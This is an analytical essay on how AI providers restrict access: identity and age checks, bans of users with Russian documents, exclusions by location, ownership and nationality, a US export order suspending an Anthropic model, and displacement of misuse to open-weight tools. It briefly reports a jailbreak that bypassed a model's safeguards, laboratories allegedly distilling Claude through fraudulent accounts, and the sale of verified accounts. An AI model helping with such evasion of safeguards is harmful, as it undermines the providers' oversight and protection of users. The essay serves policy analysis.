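Press reports and Anthropic described the company's identity checks very differently. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* opened by saying that Claude users would soon have to provide identification to use the service. According to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*, a company spokesperson told Business Insider that the check applied to "a small number of cases" in which activity suggested fraud or abuse. In June, the company added that verification gave people with flagged accounts a way to appeal.

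Anthropic's rules fall between these accounts. According to its help page, users may have to verify when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Only some users are asked, so TechRadar's opening was too broad. But the spokespeople's description was narrower than the rules, because routine checks and attempts to use certain capabilities need not involve any suspicious behaviour. Anthropic doesn't list which capabilities may require verification.

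The privacy policy that took effect on 8 July is no more precise. It allows Anthropic to ask for proof of age or identity "in certain circumstances", and CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* noted that the company didn't say which. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the July changes to the consumer plans, Free, Pro and Max. Business customers have separate agreements, though the help page now describes a check for organisations too.

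Chinese news sites also linked the policy to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a flight. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026) said complex agent tasks would probably trigger an identity check. Anthropic's summary of the policy covers agents and verification under separate headings and doesn't connect them.

The Next Web found it hard to separate the policy from the US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had responded to that order by suspending both models because it couldn't verify nationality. NDTV's *Why Anthropic May Ask You For Your Government ID, Biometric Data* reports that Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic denied any connection. The dates support him, as the policy text that ConductAtlas compared with the previous version gives a publication date of 8 June, four days before the order.

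The benefit of the identity check depends partly on what Anthropic would have done without it. Suppose Anthropic flags 1,000 accounts, 600 belonging to abusers and 400 to innocent users, and that 30 per cent of the abusers and 90 per cent of the innocent users complete the check and get their accounts back. If Anthropic would otherwise have banned everyone it flagged, the check saves 360 innocent users from a ban but also lets 180 abusers stay. If it would otherwise have left the accounts open, the check removes 420 abusers, but 40 innocent users lose their accounts and another 360 have to hand over a passport to keep theirs.

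### Bans after showing a Russian passport

In October 2026, some people reported losing their accounts immediately after completing the identity check. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from people who had used Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. According to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), Anthropic had taken the subscription payment two days earlier. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences.

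Anthropic bars use from Russia, but its published guidance doesn't list Russian citizenship as a ground for suspension. A passport is poor evidence of where someone lives. If Anthropic treated Russian passports as evidence that people were in Russia, it wrongly banned emigrants. However, Tech Times UK found no independently verified evidence that nationality caused the bans.

The account blocks may have other explanations. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* reported that requests for identification usually followed suspicious activity, though some were spot checks. Another man who complained appeared to be in Russia, and his appeal failed. Kommersant's *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль* found people who had passed the check and kept their accounts. It also reported that many Russians pay for Claude through intermediaries,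 which may look suspicious.

A blogger's poll in November found that 50 of 76 people (66 per cent) who had shown Russian documents lost access, compared with 16 of 33 (48 per cent) who had shown foreign ones, according to Inc. Russia. The poll is weak evidence of discrimination, because the groups were small, people who had lost their accounts had more reason to respond, and users with Russian documents were probably more likely to be connecting from Russia. But the high rate in both groups suggests that passing the document check often wasn't enough to keep access.

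Anthropic has also become less clear about why it bans users after verification. An earlier version of its help page listed four reasons, including use by minors and opening an account from an unsupported location. The newer version refers to "a variety of reasons" and mentions only repeated violations of its policy or terms. Both versions offer an appeal, but users can't easily write a convincing one if they don't know whether the problem was their passport, their location or something they typed.

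### Age checks need less information

Some of the alarm about identity checks came from confusing them with age checks, which aim to protect children. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* reported that in January 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is a minor. It uses the account's age, when the person is active, how they use the service and the age they gave. If the system classifies a user as probably under 18, ChatGPT blocks some content. A misclassified adult can lift the limits with a selfie, an official document or both.

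In June, a developer posted a screenshot of ChatGPT asking for a document and a live video. Wallstreetcn took it as a sign that identity checks were spreading to ordinary users. The request could equally have come from the age system, so the screenshot is weak evidence of a new measure against misuse.

Anthropic uses a different company, Yoti, for age checks. Claude is only for adults, and *Age assurance on Claude* explains that Anthropic disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. Their owners can get them back by proving their age, and they don't have to show a document because Yoti can estimate age from a selfie. Yoti deletes the images as soon as it has checked them and tells Anthropic only whether the person passed.

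A provider can delete all the data from an age check because it only needs to establish once that the user is old enough. To keep out a banned person, it has to retain some data, or that person could return without being recognized. Identity checks therefore pose a greater privacy risk partly because they rely on retained data to prevent misuse. The July policy obscures this difference by describing both checks in a single clause.

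### Privacy and the risk of a leak

Huxiu described chatbots as a "tree hollow", a Chinese expression for somewhere to confide secrets anonymously. People ask them about debts, illnesses and violent partners, and some would ask less if they had to show a passport first. People on free accounts lose the most anonymity, because subscribers have usually given a name and card number already, though a face template and passport number reveal more.

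Anthropic says on its help page that it uses verification data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and doesn't train models on it. It also promises not to share the data beyond the user, Anthropic and its fraud-prevention partners unless the law requires it. Its privacy policy, which covers personal data in general, allows more sharing. According to ConductAtlas's comparison, Anthropic may give such data to the police or other authorities if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, deal with illegal activity or enforce its terms. The old policy included some of these grounds too. A cautious user would do better to rely on the privacy policy than on the help page.

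A leak would be hard to repair because people can't replace their face the way they can a stolen password. Vineet Kumar, founder of the CyberPeace Foundation, told NDTV that collecting identity documents and biometric data creates "a significant concentration of sensitive information". The forum post on OpenAI's check included concerns about contractors that "get hacked" or go bankrupt and sell what they hold.

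Persona has already had a security problem. Biometric Update reports that investigators found part of Persona's website code exposed on a server authorised for US government use. The Next Web reports that about 2,500 files were accessible and that nobody has fully explained how sensitive they were. Neither report establishes that anyone's passport or selfie leaked. Persona fixed the problem and said it didn't work with federal agencies.

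The incident happened while the messaging platform Discord was testing Persona's age checks. Its users were already objecting because one of Persona's investors was Founders Fund, a venture firm led by Peter Thiel, who co-founded the surveillance software company Palantir. Discord apologised for not explaining the test and dropped the plan. Anthropic chose Persona anyway. Founders Fund has also invested in Anthropic, which makes the choice look worse but isn't evidence that Persona handles data badly.

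The law offers some protection. An Illinois statute sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for companies that collect facial geometry without proper consent, and Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a case under it. Anthropic's policy describes verification as something users "choose". That may help establish consent, but people who would lose a paid account by refusing have little choice.

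### People who can't pass and people who borrow an identity

Both companies turn away some honest people because they lack an accepted document. Neither company accepts digital identity cards, mobile driving licences or temporary paper documents, so someone waiting for a replacement licence may be unable to verify. OpenAI accepts documents only from the countries and territories it supports, though it helps migrants by accepting residence permits and work authorisation cards. A person with no official photo identification can't pass either company's check.

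Users with an accepted type of document can still fail the check if the photograph is blurred or the face doesn't match the selfie. Anthropic lets users try several times and then contact its staff. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, which covers checks on ordinary users, says the company can't make exceptions, but that people who have trouble with the process can contact it.

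A determined abuser can buy an account that someone else has verified, which most honest users would never consider. Inc. Russia describes a trade in Claude accounts that sellers have verified with other people's documents. A live selfie can stop someone who has only stolen a passport, but not someone who gets the passport's owner to sit in front of the camera. The person whose identity was used is also at risk, because the provider may hold them responsible for what the buyer does.

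Verification also tells a provider little about who uses an account afterwards. Checking the legitimate customer's passport would not have stopped the criminals who used a stolen API key, and a reseller can pass a check once and then serve people the provider has never identified.

Anthropic doesn't ask every user to verify who they are, so some banned users can return without a false identity. Roman Dushkin, the founder of a Russian company, told Kommersant that an employee who had lost access opened a new account and carried on working.

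### Is there evidence that misuse fell?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages on verification give no figures for misuse before and after the checks began. They also omit how many people the companies asked to verify their identity, how many passed, and how many gave up. OpenAI has required verification for some models since April 2025, so it should be able to compare verified and unverified organisations, at least roughly.

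Anthropic's published ban counts can't show what identity verification changes, because they include bans for regional violations as well as crime. Verification could even increase the number of bans at first, if it helped Anthropic identify a banned person's other accounts.

A more useful measure would be how often people return after a ban, with and without a document check. Anthropic would also have to count people who return using borrowed identities, and it can count only those it detects. If it missed most of them, the return rate would appear to fall even though the same people were still using Claude under other names.

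## Why are whole countries and ownership groups shut out?

A provider that can't tell which users are dangerous can exclude a whole group it considers risky, including members who have done nothing wrong. In July 2024, OpenAI cut off developers in China and several other places based on their location. In September 2025, Anthropic excluded companies based on who owned them. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to exclude users by nationality, and the company ended up cutting off everyone.

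### Location, ownership and nationality

To block a country, a provider usually starts by checking the user's IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and roughly indicates where the user is. A VPN (virtual private network) defeats this check by passing the user's traffic through a computer somewhere else. The block therefore misses people in the excluded country who use a VPN and stops visitors and foreign residents who don't.

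Even an honest customer may not know where its traffic comes from. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer whom OpenAI warned about traffic from unsupported regions. The developer wanted to comply but used several API keys and couldn't tell which one was responsible. After the developer asked repeatedly, OpenAI's support staff said that about 5 per cent of the traffic came from China or Hong Kong. The source was apparently an app on Cloudflare, a company that runs customers' software on servers around the world.

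To exclude companies by ownership, a provider has to find out who their shareholders are and who owns those shareholders. Suppose a Chinese company holds 60 per cent of a firm in Singapore, which holds 60 per cent of a software company in Dublin. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 36 per cent of the Dublin company. It can still control the Dublin company, because it controls the Singapore firm, which can outvote the Dublin company's other shareholders. A provider that only multiplied the stakes would let the Dublin company in.

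An IP address or a share register doesn't show a user's nationality. Checking passports isn't enough either, because US export rules treat lawful permanent residents much like citizens. A provider that checked only passports would wrongly exclude a Canadian with a green card. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on Anthropic's model weights would affect only employees who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents.

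| Basis of the rule | What the provider has to know | Harmless users it shuts out | Dangerous users it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Where the user is | Travellers, foreign residents, and customers whose software runs on a server there | People with a VPN, and subsidiaries abroad |
| Ownership | Who controls the customer, through every layer of shareholders | Staff of foreign-owned firms whose work has nothing to do with the state | Front companies, and employees who use personal accounts |
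| Nationality | Each user's citizenship and residence status | Emigrants and foreign staff, including the provider's own | Citizens who work for a foreign state, and anyone who borrows a citizen's account |

A provider can also enforce a rule about one thing, such as location, using information about another, such as nationality. Anthropic would have done this if it took Russian passports as a sign that people were in Russia.

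### OpenAI cuts off Chinese developers

OpenAI had never officially offered ChatGPT in mainland China, but many Chinese start-ups were building products on its models through the API. Late on 24 June 2024, they began receiving emails warning that, from 9 July, OpenAI would take further measures against traffic from unsupported regions, according to Daily Sabah's *Chinese AI firms court OpenAI users as it plans API restrictions* (2024). ChinaTalk's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* also lists Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea as affected.

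OpenAI told Reuters that it was "taking additional steps to block API traffic" from regions where it did not support access. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* noted on the day the block began that the company had given no specific reason for it. OpenAI had not publicly accused the developers of anything except being in an unsupported region.

ChinaTalk expected the block to hurt two groups most: makers of simple apps that pass users' questions to OpenAI's models, and Chinese laboratories that trained their own models on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI had a commercial interest in stopping the laboratories' practice, known as distillation, and this may have been a motive for the block. The app makers were ordinary customers, but a block based on location could not separate them from the laboratories.

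The Chinese government was also keeping OpenAI out. Companies must register chatbots and similar services with the authorities before offering them to the public in China, and OpenAI had registered none. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI's move to restrict access to mainland China, Hong Kong* (2024) predicted that the restriction would have limited immediate impact because people in China already needed a VPN or some other indirect route to use OpenAI's services.

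Many developers carried on despite the block. Jiang, in *As OpenAI blocks China, developers scramble to keep GPT access through VPNs*, reported that on the day of the cut-off developers turned to VPNs and third-party providers while planning to move to Chinese models. Some companies had a legitimate alternative because Microsoft sold access to the same OpenAI models through its own cloud service. In the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong, as OpenAI curbs API access*, Microsoft said that OpenAI "makes its own decisions" and that nothing had changed for eligible customers in Hong Kong, whom it served from computers elsewhere. A developer's access could therefore depend on whether it bought the models from OpenAI or Microsoft.

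### Chinese rivals compete for the excluded customers

Chinese AI companies started advertising to OpenAI's customers within about two days of the warning emails. Zhipu, a Beijing company, was the first, with what it called a "special house-moving plan", according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI's ban on Chinese access to ChatGPT to spur growth* (2024). Another start-up, Baichuan, promised that switching would take as little as five minutes.

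These companies charge by the token, and most of their offers included free ones:

- Zhipu offered 150 million and Alibaba Cloud 22 million, as reported in TechNode's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (2024).
- Baidu, the search company, offered to match whatever a customer had been using at OpenAI. It moved customers over for nothing but charged for extras such as further training.
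- Tencent Cloud gave new users 100 million until the end of July, according to Daily Mirror's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China*.

The companies gave up less with these offers than it appears. They were already in a price war. Baidu had made some of its less powerful models free earlier in the year, and Alibaba had priced one of its main models well below GPT-4. OpenAI's block also gave them customers who already paid for AI and suddenly needed a new supplier.

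Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, predicted that the block would "only accelerate" the growth of China's AI industry. His company had its own language model, so he stood to gain from that growth. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which reported his prediction and disclosed the ownership in the article. These interests don't make the prediction wrong, but none of these reports includes figures on how many developers switched, or how many stayed after the free tokens ran out.

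### Anthropic's rule on who owns the customer

OpenAI blocked traffic by location, so a Chinese company could avoid the block by working through a subsidiary abroad. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic set out to close that gap in its own service with the rule that bars companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions.

Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that companies would find such demands hard to resist wherever they operated and whatever their employees wanted. On this view, a customer's good record offers little assurance, because the government could direct the company to act differently later.

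The rule can also cover companies below the 50 per cent ownership threshold. Anthropic barred organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from places such as China, and gave majority ownership as one example. A company with a 40 per cent Chinese shareholder could therefore fall under the rule if that shareholder controlled its board. The majority test refers to ownership by companies, so it is unclear how Anthropic would treat a London firm owned by one Chinese citizen.

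The Financial Times named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies the rule could affect, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. Their foreign subsidiaries employ people in countries where Anthropic offers Claude. A programmer at one of these subsidiaries could use Claude at home but not at work, even if her job was to fix the payroll software.

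Anthropic's restriction on sales to Chinese firms was new because it applied to a customer's owners. OpenAI had blocked Chinese developers fourteen months earlier, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's restriction the first by a US AI company on sales to China. A comment in TRT World more carefully described it as the first "formal, public prohibition of this kind" by a major US AI company.

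An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic some revenue. Anthropic deserves some credit for sincerity for giving up sales, but it also had a commercial reason for the rule. Its announcement mentioned both the military risk and the risk that Chinese firms would use Claude to compete with American ones. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had publicly argued for technological sanctions on China, particularly after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released an advanced model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). He may well have believed that national security and Anthropic's business both required the policy, and an outsider can't measure how much each mattered.

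In mid-September of that year, Anthropic detected the kind of state-linked misuse it had feared, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign it calls GTG-1002. The campaign did not come through a subsidiary that had declared its owners. Hackers who work for an intelligence service have good reason to hide that when they open an account. An ownership rule can make a lawful company stop using Claude, and it gives Anthropic grounds to close an account once it has traced the owner, but it does little to help Anthropic find people who lie.

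### The distillation accusations of 2026

In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that Chinese companies "could" use its models for distillation. In 2026 it accused three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, of doing so through fraudulent accounts, and it attributed another large pool of banned accounts to Alibaba.

If these accusations are right, they support Anthropic's reason for the rule but also show how poorly it works against its most important targets. Moonshot and Alibaba could not lawfully use Claude, yet by Anthropic's account they kept using it under false names. A Chinese-owned manufacturer that gave its real name would have lost access immediately. Most bans affect honest users more than those who lie about who they are, but the difference is especially large for a ban based on ownership because it covers so many companies that had no plan to copy anything.

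Anthropic based the accusations on its own records. Even if the facts are right, the laboratories may have a legal defense, because Henderson and Lemley's doubts about copyright and terms of use apply here too. The law may therefore not support the word "theft". That defense would not excuse opening accounts under false names, which is a separate wrong.

Fear of distillation also came up when the US government acted against Anthropic's models. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to the restricted Mythos 5 family of models, and worried that the group might copy them. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their talks about the Fable 5 jailbreak, and that it blocks access from inside China. That doesn't rule out the suspected access,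 since a group linked to China can work from another country. Outsiders had already gained access to Mythos once, in April, using information from a data breach.

### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The company would need a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

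The second part of that phrase was the difficult one. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains the legal idea behind it, the "deemed export". Under US law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign IP addresses, because a German student in Boston would still have had access. Lutnick's wording also covered Americans abroad, so it restricted access by location as well as nationality.

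Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warned that such controls could keep out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that it had roughly 90 minutes to comply, but a source close to the company said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that officials first telephoned and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Either way, the company did not have time to check hundreds of millions of people.

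More time would not have fully solved the problem, because many people use Claude through another company's software, and Anthropic may see only that company's API key. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised customers to work out whether foreign employees, contractors or affiliates could reach the models indirectly, for example through a sales platform or an automated agent. To obey a nationality rule without shutting down, Anthropic would have had to rely on each business customer to check its own staff, and perhaps its own customers.

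Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone. Claude Opus 4.8 and its other models stayed available, so most customers could still use a weaker model. But Americans in the United States lost access to Fable 5 because of an order that did not apply to them. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the focus on foreigners was probably a by-product of the only legal tool officials could use immediately, rather than an attempt to cut off Europe. That seems likely, because the government was worried about a fault in a product, and the law most readily available to it distinguished people by nationality.

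The order may have gone beyond what the law allowed. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied partly on a rule against exports that could end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using that rule to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had also said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring some remote access under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it. One Anthropic customer, which has employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

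The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and the exemption covered foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because Anthropic knew exactly which organisations were using it. Fable 5, which had millions of unidentified users, remained restricted until the government withdrew the controls on 30 June.

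In return, Anthropic committed to looking for security risks, telling officials about malicious activity and working with them on standards for new models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. Spencer Fane, another law firm, points out that his letter gave no criteria for doing so and no process for appeal, and that customers had no say at any stage.

### What was the government's reason?

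The order followed the Amazon researchers' report of a bypass, not misuse by customers. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that nobody had shown it a bypass that had led to harm. The suspension was therefore an anticipatory restriction, although officials imposed it on the provider.

Lutnick gave no basis for his concern in the letter, so the government's reasons are known mainly from what officials said afterwards. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote on X the next day that a trusted partner had found a way through the barrier between the public model and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said that Amodei had refused to fix this or withdraw the model, and that the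 government then acted "reluctantly".

A source close to Anthropic denied to Fox Business that the company had refused to fix anything, and complained that officials had given it no details. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been at a wellness retreat that day. These claims are mostly anonymous and come from people with a position to defend, so they don't show who was being unreasonable.

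At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also part of the Commerce Department, makes such evaluations. Anthropic said on 30 June that researchers at the same centre had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, because strong safeguards may still have one serious gap. But that makes it more important to know what the evaluation found, which Kessler did not reveal.

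Anthropic's best evidence is its finding that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In its tests, these included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. After programmers in Ohio lost access to Fable 5, hackers in Moscow or Beijing could still download Kimi K2.7 without any American company's permission.

If that result is right, the suspension denied foreign attackers almost none of the capabilities Amazon had demonstrated. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. The government may still have feared that the same technique would open up more of Mythos's abilities than the researchers had tried to use. Anthropic's comparison can't rule that out, because it covered only the flaws in the report. Officials had a reasonable case for asking for a few days to investigate, but much less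 justification for keeping the model from hundreds of millions of people for more than two weeks after weaker models had matched the result.

Some critics suspected that the order was revenge. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' models. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, by the end of June, officials had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That makes it harder to believe that they were concerned only with Anthropic, though OpenAI received a request before its launch and Anthropic received an order after its own.

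### Does the security argument justify excluding a group?

Anthropic's argument for the ownership rule is strongest when a government can give a company orders and the provider can't see the result. A Chinese chip designer might ask Claude the same questions whether the chip will end up in a games console or a missile. Checking employees' identities would not help, since they may not know how their work will be used. The provider then has to judge the organisation, and an ownership rule is at least based on who has power over it.

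The argument is much weaker when the rule depends on location or nationality. An app maker in Hong Kong may be harder for the Chinese state to direct than a big company's subsidiary in Singapore, but OpenAI's block applied to the app maker. Tehran probably can't enforce an order against an Iranian student who has settled in Canada, although a government can threaten relatives at home. These people lose access because of what somebody else in the same category might do, and good behaviour won't restore it. The order against Fable 5 went further by treating citizens of Britain and Japan like citizens of China.

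The US government had also just shown that it could direct an American AI company at short notice by private letter. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the cut-off another step towards normalising such interruptions of foreign services. Anthropic's staff wanted to keep Fable 5 running, but their wishes made no difference, so a French hospital could use Anthropic's own reasoning to avoid American suppliers. The governments wanted different things in the two cases, but a customer abroad has to plan for both.

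A security reason can be true even when the company also has a commercial motive, but that motive gives outsiders cause to ask for evidence, particularly when the company excludes its competitors along with everyone else in their country. OpenAI gave almost no evidence in 2024. Anthropic has published much more about distillation and state-sponsored hacking, though nearly all of it comes from its own investigators.

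The objection that exclusion strengthens rivals is plausible but hard to test. Chinese companies gained customers from OpenAI's block, and by 2026 one of them had a model that could match Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report. But China already had more than 200 language models before the block, 117 of them approved for public use, so its industry would have grown anyway. Anthropic's accusations also count against the objection, because laboratories that had everything they needed at home would not have gone to such trouble to reach Claude.

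American politicians had a similar worry about the Fable 5 order. They wrote in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) that it raised important questions about American competitiveness. A foreign business that lost Fable 5 without warning in June got it back in July, but it now knows that the US government can take the model away again. It has good reason to keep a backup ready, which could be an open-weight model on its own computers that neither Anthropic nor Lutnick can switch off.

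## Where does misuse go when a hosted service tightens?

When OpenAI cut off developers in China, many kept using its models through VPNs or planned to switch to Chinese ones. Abusers have similar options when a filter blocks them. Displacement occurs when misuse moves to another tool after a provider restricts the first one. It can cancel much of a filter's benefit, while the filter still blocks just as many ordinary requests.

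### What a blocked abuser can do next

Someone whose harmful request fails can react in four ways:

- Give up, because the fun or profit isn't worth more effort.
- Keep trying on the same service, with the same account or a new one.
- Move to another hosted service that has weaker filters or asks fewer questions.
- Move to an open-weight model, which its developer can't control.

A provider can recognise only the abusers who persist, because they cause more blocked requests. People who give up and people who move to another service both cause fewer, so the provider can't tell them apart. AI Forensics found that the share of sexualised pictures from the Grok account had dropped sharply by mid-January 2026. That was good evidence about the account, but it couldn't show how many of the people who had made such pictures were now making them elsewhere.

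Where users go next depends partly on their technical skill. A user could undress a stranger with Grok just by writing a short reply to her photograph. Running an open-weight image model means choosing one, installing it and working out why it fails, and many people who acted on a whim won't bother. But they need little skill once somebody else puts such a model behind a simple website.

Hardware and its cost also affect where misuse goes. A good home computer can run many image models, but the largest language models need much more expensive machines. An abuser doesn't have to own those machines, because some companies run open-weight models and sell access to them. Such a company can see the requests and close the account, which restores some of the control that the model's developer gave up by releasing the weights.

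An abuser making a crude fake can accept a weaker model, but one attacking a well-defended company may need the best available. If Anthropic's accusations are right, the need for the best model may explain why Moonshot and Alibaba kept coming back to Claude even though they had models of their own.

Abusers also consider the risk of being identified. The operator of a hosted service has the user's account details, perhaps a card number and, after identity verification, passport details. The developer of an open-weight model gets none of this when someone runs it on a private computer. Strict identity checks may therefore drive away the abusers with the most to hide, who are also the ones the police most want to find.

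### How displacement changes the cost of a filter

In its simplest form, the effect of displacement is:

harm prevented = misuse blocked × (1 − share displaced)

In the earlier invented example, tightening a filter stopped 90 more misuses and blocked 24,975 more legitimate requests, or about 278 for each misuse stopped. If half of those misuses happen elsewhere instead, the tightening prevents only 45 and blocks 555 legitimate requests for each one.

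This assumes that a misuse does as much harm with the new tool as with the old one. If it doesn't, the share displaced has to be multiplied by the relative harm of the substitute:

harm prevented = misuse blocked × (1 − share displaced × relative harm)

The relative harm is below 1 if the new tool does less harm, for example because its pictures are less convincing or reach fewer people, and above 1 if it does more. Someone who downloads an open-weight model after one refusal may then have a tool that refuses nothing, and the police can't ask a provider for records of its use. The table gives the number of legitimate requests blocked per misuse prevented in the same example.

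| Share displaced | Substitute half as harmful | Equally harmful | One and a half times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 317 | 370 | 444 |
| 50% | 370 | 555 | 1,110 |
| 75% | 444 | 1,110 | Total harm rises |

In the bottom right corner, tightening the filter does more harm than good, even without counting the legitimate requests it blocks. If 75 per cent of the misuse moves to a substitute, this happens once the substitute is more than a third more harmful than the original.

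Legitimate users can also go elsewhere. If they get a good answer from another model for half of the 24,975 blocked requests, the loss is about 12,488 requests, which is again 278 for each of the 45 misuses prevented. The two effects are unlikely to cancel out exactly, because abusers can switch models without permission, while a nurse or a bank clerk may be allowed to use only one.

Anderljung and Hazell recommend comparing how much a measure reduces the harm from the misuses it affects with how much it reduces the value of the legitimate uses it affects. The reduction in harm is smaller when misuse moves elsewhere, but they don't think this rules out restrictions. They describe two researchers who had built a drug-discovery program from public data and software. In 2021, the pair used it to list more than 40,000 toxins in a few hours on a 2015 laptop, and predicted that some were deadlier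 than known chemical weapons.

No hosted service could have stopped that. But Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting such programs is desirable even if rogue actors can train their own, because the restrictions would leave fewer people able to cause harm. This is convincing when a single misuse could kill many people, since preventing even a few cases could save many lives. It is much less convincing for minor misuse that almost anyone can commit with another tool.

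### Downloadable models of real people

The best counts of image abuse cover files that people share openly. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied image models adapted to depict one particular person. To make one, someone takes an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion and trains it further on photographs of that person. This takes a modest number of photographs and a good home computer, and other people can then download the result.

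Three researchers from the Oxford Internet Institute collected every model on the sharing site Civitai whose maker had tagged it "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, with about 14.9 million downloads. Makers used the tag loosely, as one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers also examined 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, another open-weight image model, on Civitai and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They left out rarely used versions. About 2,000 of the rest depicted identifiable people, and 96 per cent of those depicted women.

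These figures show that people could easily get a substitute for hosted image generators well before X restricted Grok, but they are weaker evidence that restrictions drove anyone to it. Hawkins and colleagues note that filters often make non-consensual sexual images harder to produce with closed models, which gives abusers a reason to switch. But uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, so a better free tool may have attracted people who had never encountered a filter.

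The researchers generated no pictures themselves and couldn't see what people did with the models, so they couldn't tell how many downloads led to misuse. Only 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had an explicit tag. These tags probably understate how many people wanted the models for sexual pictures, because Civitai banned suggestive images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet.

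### Civitai's ban

Civitai restricted these models in 2025, under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that the site first stopped users from making money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find. The lost income can't have deterred many uploaders, since the Oxford researchers counted roughly $1,500 in tips for all the celebrity models together, or about four cents per model.

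In May, Civitai banned all models of real people, partly because of new laws in the United States and Europe. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the production of non-consensual pornography, "at least temporarily".

By July, Civitai users had posted more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They found and reposted the models through a Discord channel with hundreds of members. Users had time to prepare because Civitai hinted at changes before it announced the ban, then gave uploaders a short period before it deleted the files.

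This is clear evidence of displacement, at least of the files. In the Oxford sample, which predates the ban, Hugging Face had about 200 models of identifiable people, compared with almost 1,900 on Civitai. The Oxford researchers thought that models of real people probably broke Hugging Face's policy on consent, but 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade them. Hugging Face didn't answer the reporter's questions.

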